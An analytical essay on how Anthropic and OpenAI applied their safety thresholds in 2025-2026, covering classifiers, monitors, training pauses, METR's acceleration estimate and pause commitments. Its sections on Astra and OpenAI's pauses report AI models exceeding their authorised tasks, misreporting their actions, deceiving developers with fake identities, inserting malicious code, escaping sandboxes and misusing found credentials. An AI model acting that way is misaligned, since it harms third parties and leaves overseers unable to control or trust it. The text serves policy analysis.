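In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

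Anthropic had been able to show this for its earlier models, but not for Claude Opus 4, which had more knowledge of such weapons. That did not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic was still uncertain about the risk and had no compelling evidence that it was high.

On 22 May Anthropic activated the protections as a precaution and released Opus 4. It could do both on the same day because it had worked on the protections while its models were still below the threshold.

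The most visible protection is a set of classifiers, smaller models that scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. It exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, such as researchers with a legitimate need.

On the security side, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Copying 1 terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second. The slower speed would give the security team much more time to notice a theft.

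The classifiers cost money and annoy some customers. In tests of an early version, Anthropic's researchers found that the classifiers raised the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. At ten million ordinary requests a day, that would be 38,000 more refusals.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He believes the company's models would be easier to jailbreak without the policy, partly because researchers prioritized the classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

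Much of the work was coordinating people with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low, and update them whenever those systems changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade the companies that resell Anthropic's models to run the same filters. If six teams each had a 90 per cent chance of doing their part unprompted, all six would do so only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>). The written goal gave them a common reason to finish, and one officer tracked the whole effort. Karnofsky is unsure, however, whether this goal deserved so much of the company's attention.

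He thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire and build more, which he welcomes, but it also concentrated effort on a few prominent measures to protect the weights. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access.

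Karnofsky thinks the policy created the wrong incentives for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need protection against state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something similarly drastic. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

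Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, so he has a stake in the view that the old one had flaws. But his account is plausible because it explains both the success and the failure. A commitment motivates people when the required mitigation is difficult but achievable. If they think the mitigation is impossible, they have more reason to look for a way around the commitment.

### OpenAI's "High" designations

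Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so competitors' newer models cannot raise it.

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected forthcoming models to reach this level. In July it applied the designation for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but, like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution and released the product with extra safeguards.

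One of these was a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model checks only the flagged exchanges for dangerous content. If 20,000 of every million exchanges concern biology, the slower model processes only 2 per cent of the traffic. However, the second stage cannot catch what the first misses. If the first stage catches 95 per cent of the dangerous material and the second catches 85 per cent of what it receives, together they catch about 81 per cent.

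OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying customers on the day it announced the designation, so the designation did not visibly delay the product. The main drawbacks were therefore the monitoring and the harmless questions it blocked.

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. This time it restricted access as well as using filters. Security professionals could verify their identity to use the model for defensive work, and OpenAI sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model. Customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding products at once, but had to wait for access through the programming interface, which makes large-scale automation easier.

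Filters alone work badly here, partly because attackers and defenders often ask the same things. Suppose that of 100,000 requests about security flaws, 1,000 come from attackers and 99,000 from defenders. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the attackers' requests and 10 per cent of the defenders' blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,900 honest ones. If the defenders behind 80 per cent of the honest requests verify their identity and bypass the filter, it blocks only 1,980 honest requests. Attackers who obtain a false identity can bypass it too, so the company has to check applicants carefully.

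OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 was more disruptive. The company paused some of its internal work because it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity.

In all these cases, OpenAI could act without settling whether the model was dangerous. That was a sensible way to make the decisions, but it leaves little evidence about whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

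### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times. In the October 2024 version, one way to reach it was for AI to progress as much in one year as it had in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' progress in one meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold (35<sup>2</sup> is 1,225).

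Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In a risk report that month, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it.

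Version 3.1 followed on 2 April and version 3.4, the current one, on 8 July. The current wording covers both full automation and acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, which requires that:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest such rate it has recorded over at least three generations of models;
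- automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

The normal ninefold scale-up in the policy's example combines threefold growth in computing power with a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Double the rate means an 81-fold scale-up. A year with an 18-fold scale-up has twice the usual growth factor but only about 1.3 times the usual rate, because rates of exponential growth depend on logarithms:

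rate relative to normal = ln(scale-up) / ln(9).

| What happens in the year | Effective scale-up | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth in compute and efficiency | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 |
| Efficiency improves at twice the normal rate | 3 × 9 = 27 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency improves at three times the normal rate | 3 × 27 = 81 | 2 |
| Both improve at twice the normal rate | 9 × 9 = 81 | 2 |

If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, that work has to go three times as fast before Anthropic reaches the threshold. This is one reason doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Another is that researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to run.

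### METR's assessment of 5 November

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but misleading, because readers would be unlikely to guess that the company was so close to its threshold.

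For the assessment it published in November, METR had much better access than most outside reviewers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

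| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same scores, under other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

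Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who could test only public models would probably have seen less acceleration.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, so AI alone would not have doubled the pace. But under the policy, automation need only plausibly be a substantial cause, and 80 per cent is clearly enough.

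The choice of baseline is harder. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to an acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without much help from AI was already 1.2 times METR's baseline, a pace of twice METR's baseline would be only 1.67 times that maximum and would not meet the threshold. This helps explain why Cotra could read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, according to Zinner, leaned towards thinking it had not by mid-July.

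### What Anthropic decided, and what followed

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner compared three versions of the document. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that, based on what it expected, it had met the threshold, and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

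It makes sense for a company to act on expectations when benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, because waiting for the scores may delay its safety decisions until after the danger has grown. But outsiders cannot examine an expectation as they can a test result. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

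Five plans apply at this threshold:

- ambitious research into protecting the company against the best-resourced attackers;
- "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic assessments of how Claude behaves, with some study of its internal workings;
- an internal method that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's reward programme;
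- published risk reports on this work, with outside review.

Anthropic completed the jailbreak goal in October, before it announced that it had met the threshold. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with what outsiders found in the biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic told investors only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

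None of the five plans requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding and call for a strong argument that covers even state-backed attackers, but it does not promise to follow them on its own. It could therefore announce that it had crossed one of its most serious thresholds without visibly having to do much beyond the work it had already planned.

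### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's High and Critical levels concern what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, but the reasons it gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned how the model behaved. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the model went beyond what people had asked for without checking back with them.

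Exceeding instructions and failing to admit it are worse in combination. If a model exceeds its instructions in 2 per cent of tasks and reports this honestly nine times out of ten, its user is unaware of a violation in 0.2 per cent of tasks. If it exceeds them in 4 per cent of tasks and admits it only half the time, hidden violations rise tenfold, to 2 per cent of tasks, although total violations only double.

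On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model it had planned to release in October. It kept the base model to build later versions of GPT-6 and worked on the failings that had stopped the release. The unreleased model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is now public, so customers lost one version and had to wait longer for an improved model.

Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI cancelled the launch the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because a company under such commercial pressure may choose differently next time, and so may its competitors.

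OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so it evidently had some internal standard. But it did not cite a High or Critical level as a reason, and nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision by comparing test scores with a published limit. The decision is best described as a judgement made outside the capability thresholds.

Comparing the new model with its predecessor also makes it hard to tell how strict the standard was. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Jackson reports that in simulations the model attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models, created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so the results may not reflect how it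 behaves in ordinary use. But if a new model only has to behave no worse than the last one, a badly behaved model sets a low standard for all that follow. A fixed limit on, say, the share of tasks in which the model hides what it did would avoid this.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI also halted the training of its latest models twice in three months. It first did so in July, after disclosing that its agents had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources to safety work and had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

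The second halt came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In one, its agents found developer keys for a Department of Education website but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points to a separate cause, a containment failure on 20 September that OpenAI described in its incident report.

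OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. This promise has the "then" part of an if-then commitment, but the "if" part was an accident that had already happened. The promise also let OpenAI decide when it was confident enough. A better rule would specify which failures stop training, such as any escape from a restricted environment, and what the company must demonstrate before it starts again.

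The public evidence therefore suggests that incidents, and management's judgement of them, caused both halts. Existing rules may have contributed, since OpenAI was also applying its Critical cyber threshold to Astra in August, but that threshold led only to a partial pause. OpenAI used the incidents as grounds for completely stopping training of its latest models.

### How often companies added safeguards, restricted access, delayed or stopped

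| Decision | What prompted it | New safeguards | Restricted access | Delay | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Written threshold, not ruled out | Yes | Only for blocked topics | None announced | No |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Written threshold, not ruled out | Yes | Only for blocked topics | None announced | No |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Written threshold, not ruled out | Yes | Yes | For the programming interface | No |
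| OpenAI, possibly Critical in cybersecurity, August 2026 | Written threshold, not ruled out | Yes | Yes, inside the company | For some internal work | Partial |
| OpenAI, training pauses, July and September 2026 | Incidents | Required before work resumed | Not the main response | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Judgement about alignment tests | Planned for later versions | No release at all | Until a successor was ready | Of one release |
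| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Written threshold, met on expectation | Some complete, others planned | None announced | None announced | No |

The responses in all seven rows included new safeguards, although in some the company had only planned or promised them. Two rows include broad restrictions on access, not counting the model that OpenAI withheld completely. Four rows include some delay, and only the row on OpenAI's training pauses includes a general halt to training.

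The five written thresholds led to one partial halt and no cancelled releases. One explanation is that the thresholds worked as intended, because Anthropic and OpenAI had prepared safeguards in time and didn't need to stop. This fits the biological cases well but automated research less well, because Anthropic didn't plan to halt that research even if it lacked the strong argument it recommends to the industry.

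The more drastic decisions followed behaviour that people had already seen in tests or in the outside world. Such evidence is easier to act on than an estimate of what a novice might do with a model's help, and by September OpenAI was also under public pressure. But the evidence in the Hugging Face attack came from a real victim, and companies need to act on the risk of a pandemic before there are any victims.

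## Keeping a commitment when competitors do not

A company that stops work before anyone has been harmed loses money immediately, while its competitors carry on. It may have promised to stop in its safety policy, but unlike a party to a contract, who normally needs the other party's consent to change the terms, it can change that policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and the company sees a 10 per cent chance of ever having to pause. Promising to pause then has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the promise is worth making if it earns $2 billion worth of trust from staff, customers and governments. But if a model does cross the threshold, the company faces the full $10 billion cost, and breaking its promise would cost it only the $2 billion of trust. It will then probably rewrite the policy, even if it was sincere at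 the start.

Rewriting a commitment takes some effort. Karnofsky began to press for a looser policy at Anthropic in February 2025, and the company adopted one a year later. Such a slow process protects a commitment from a manager who has a launch next month, but not from competition that lasts for years.

### Escape clauses

In 2023, METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer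 safe".

This admission is the most important part of the clause. A company would find it too embarrassing to make just to save a product launch, and it would give governments a warning from a source with strong reasons to stay silent. In 2024, Karnofsky offered a much looser sample clause, which would release a company once "some actor who is not adhering" to similar commitments was close to building more capable models. A company could invoke that clause just by pointing to a fast rival.

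The clauses companies adopted vary just as much. Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how Anthropic widened its clause between the first and second versions of its policy.

| Clause | What competitors must have done | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Created unacceptably high risks by scaling | Exhaust the alternatives and admit that its own scaling is unsafe |
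| Anthropic, 2023 | Caused an "extreme emergency", for example by scaling recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe | Show that loosening its restrictions would help |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective |
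| Google, 2026 | Released similarly capable models with few mitigations | Judge that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's current policy has no such escape clause because it no longer makes a general promise that would need one. It keeps part of METR's admission by committing Anthropic to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks from other developers. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and proceeds partly because of what competitors are doing, it must publish a comparison with them, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

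Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, now thinks the 2023 wording was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. A company whose test results are ambiguous cannot show that its scaling is safe, but it cannot honestly announce that it is unsafe either. It therefore could not honestly use the exit in METR's clause and would remain bound by its promise.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

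Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

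Anthropic's own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections. The new policy moves security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights into the recommendations, along with a strong safety argument at the threshold for automated AI research. The old policy had required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" at that threshold that it had dealt with the risks. The new policy also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy.

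In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. The goals are not hard commitments, but Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and performance reviews to give staff enough reason to meet them.

Williams and Freund point out that the old commitments were also conditional, because of the escape clause, but the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the strong safeguards used to stay in force in that case and are now optional.

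Anthropic said it amended its policy because of a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leads to a bad result for all. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore used its general power to amend the policy, which had no conditions about competitors, rather than its escape clause.

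Readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause. In April the company clarified that it could whenever it thought a pause appropriate, as any company can with or without a policy. The July version says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on the day of its release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that Anthropic set the old targets by working out what would make the risk low, without asking what it could achieve. He cites RAND, a research organisation, which wrote that security against the best-resourced states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. He thought Anthropic had committed itself to a pause of perhaps several years.

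Karnofsky also argues that the prospect of pausing alone distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down even if its competitors did not. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

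According to its own log, Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It also wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. That left room for competitive pressure to influence the decision, because people making a subjective judgement tend to find reasons to avoid an answer that could be very expensive.

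This is a good argument that Anthropic should not have judged its own case, but a weaker one for removing the pause, because any threshold that places a burden on a company creates the same pressure. Removing the burden makes it easier for the company to be honest about having crossed the threshold, but crossing it then has less effect. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

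Karnofsky also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, and that it would help them raise money and recruit. Since Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, governments might conclude that it was raising a false alarm. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose ending it without a winner, so a company that has fallen behind would also have less influence over regulation. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but does not trust anyone to define them in advance.

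He goes further and doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. Events in 2026 have fit that prediction so far. OpenAI stopped training its latest models after incidents, while its written threshold for cyberattacks led only to a partial pause.

### Whether Anthropic had made a promise

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from the policy's early days, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger described how things could go well if labs committed to stop scaling at particular capabilities and resumed only after meeting safety targets. Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment includes a delay "if needed" and makes no exception for competitors, although the same article later discusses escape clauses.

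In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not follow the Sirens, and had urged him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He said he had also told them that no company could protect its weights against state hackers on the policy's schedule and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it, but they dismissed this.

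According to Habryka, the belief that Anthropic would meet the standard affected other decisions. Some people told him it was important to build powerful AI before China did. When he replied that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. Other critics wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

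His main defence is that the policy always allowed revision and warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Habryka answers that employees had told him only that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, which is very different from promising to pause only if everyone else does. If the promise depended on competitors, the company could have said so directly.

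Hubinger and Habryka also disagreed about what it means to commit. Hubinger had once disputed a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He still thinks he was right, because the text stated the conditions, and whether the company might later change the text was a separate question. Habryka compares this to a website that tells a user it will never pass on their private messages, then a week later amends its privacy policy, sends the messages to strangers, and says it had only been describing the policy as it then stood.

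The analogy is fair about the word "commit", which people use to rule out a later change of mind. It is less fair about the reason for the change, because the website gains at its user's expense, while Anthropic argues that pausing alone would make the world less safe. The policy's terms allowed Anthropic to amend it, but the company had let outsiders believe it had promised more. Karnofsky concedes this and holds the company responsible for the impression.

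Hubinger's other reply is that such policies were always meant to lead to regulation, which now looks unlikely, so Anthropic has turned to transparency instead. Early supporters did say this. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, for example, said that voluntary action by companies would not be enough. But if the plan depended on regulation, the plan's failure is a reason to campaign harder for regulation, as Williams and Freund argue. They find that Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own reasoning calls for.

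Williams and Freund initially had a rather negative view of Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They thought it could keep its promise to pause and fall behind competitors, leave the promise in place and later use the escape clause, or openly drop the promise and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option, but they still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

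Anthropic could also have kept the pause as its default and given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to lift it if competitors' conduct made the pause pointless. Karnofsky could object that the trust would have faced that decision almost immediately, since the security targets were out of reach. Even so, the trust, rather than the company's managers, would have had to make and defend the decision.

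### When a conditional promise works

Whether a company can safely promise to wait depends on what its competitors want. The table shows the possible outcomes for two developers, A and B, that have each reached a dangerous capability and can either wait for safeguards or continue. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

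| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A does best to wait too, since 4 is more than 3. If B continues, A does best to continue, since 2 is more than 0. The same is true for B. Both want the safe outcome, but each is afraid of waiting alone. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4*q* to A and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Waiting is better only if

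4*q* > *q* + 2, so *q* > 2/3.

A may well not be confident enough that B will wait, and then both continue even though neither wants to. They can solve this if each promises to wait when the other does, provided each can see what the other is doing. Both have a reason to keep the promise, and neither risks being left behind. Even an unconditional pause by A would work here if B believed A would keep to it, because B would then prefer to wait as well.

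Now suppose that A's preferences stay the same, but B mainly wants to catch up and doesn't worry much about the danger.

| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |

B continues whatever A does, because continuing gets it 5 instead of 2 if A pauses, and 3 instead of 0 if A continues. If A pauses alone, B gets its best result and A gets its worst. A conditional promise doesn't help either. If A offers to pause as long as B does, B refuses, because it values a joint pause at 2 and an open race at 3.

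This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. If B valued a joint pause at 4 instead of 2, it would still be tempted to cheat, but it would prefer the joint pause to the race, so an agreement with good inspections could work. Karnofsky argues that the present situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes some companies near the frontier would not want the agreement at all. He does not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

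If a government penalized any developer that continued by more than 3 units, B would do better to wait, whatever A did. A cannot impose such a penalty on B, which is why both Karnofsky and his critics discuss governments.

Real competition probably resembles a mix of the two tables. When OpenAI proposed shared limits in November 2026 and Anthropic offered to collaborate on measurements, the two leading companies behaved more like the developers in the first table, although proposals are easy to make. But a third company with B's preferences in the second table could spoil an agreement between them.

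*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme that suits the situation in the first table. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers are notified. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only once adequate precautions are in place. If all the developers want to avoid the danger, this notice removes their fear of pausing alone. But a rival from the second table would learn from the same notice when to speed up.

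### Anthropic's three commitments about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

In the commitment closest to the first table, Anthropic promises to wait if its competitors do. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay development and deployment until it can. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). A single competitor with B's preferences in the second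 table would release Anthropic from the commitment.

The commitment also does not require Anthropic to act first. If every company adopted the same text, each could wait for evidence from the others and none would have to act. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by publishing evidence of its own safety work, but the appendix allows it to continue in the meantime.

Another commitment applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If it has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require itself to make a strong safety argument and will delay work as needed. Neither table describes this case, because no rival is close enough to exploit the pause. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If the lead were six months and the safety work took nine months, the company could resume with a third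 of the safety work unfinished.

The first half of that condition may already hold, since Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold based on what it expected from future models. The second half probably doesn't, because OpenAI's best public model was only three points behind on Anthropic's own capability index.

Under the last commitment, if a competitor has clearly better protection against one of the risks Anthropic prioritises, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This could work in either table because the commitment covers only cheap improvements, and making them gives a rival little advantage. But that limit also excludes the expensive safeguards that the dispute is about.

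Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these scenarios apply. Karnofsky regards the commitments mainly as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and drawbacks. That seems right, since the only two commitments that could lead to a pause depend on facts that competitors have good reason to hide.

### How firm the written policies are

The most detailed attempt to measure company commitments comes from the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored three areas and another scored the fourth, governance, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores. A criterion gets 0 per cent if the framework does not mention it,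 25 per cent if the framework partly addresses it and 100 per cent if the framework addresses it in an exemplary way. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will".

| Company | Overall (%) | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
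| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Best existing text on every criterion | 54 | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 |

The median score is 18 per cent. The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the industry's best text for each criterion. It would score three times the median, which means much of the weakness comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already written. Even this company would do badly at analysing risks, where good methods may not exist yet.

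Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not conduct, against a deliberately demanding standard, so the low totals don't mean that the companies do only a fifth of what they should. A company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had committed to share. The scores also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

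Most AI companies' frameworks discuss pausing in terms such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and executives usually have final authority. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it will tolerate. Several measure their risk against competitors, and Stelling and colleagues note that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. This somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that it cannot count on everyone else.

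Anthropic's policy of May 2025 received the top score, but less than a year later the company removed the policy's promise to pause. A high score for a voluntary policy therefore remains valid only while the company is willing to keep the text.

### Thresholds that moved

Companies have revised their policies in both directions, and some revisions did both at once.

| Revision | What changed | Direction |
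|---|---|---|
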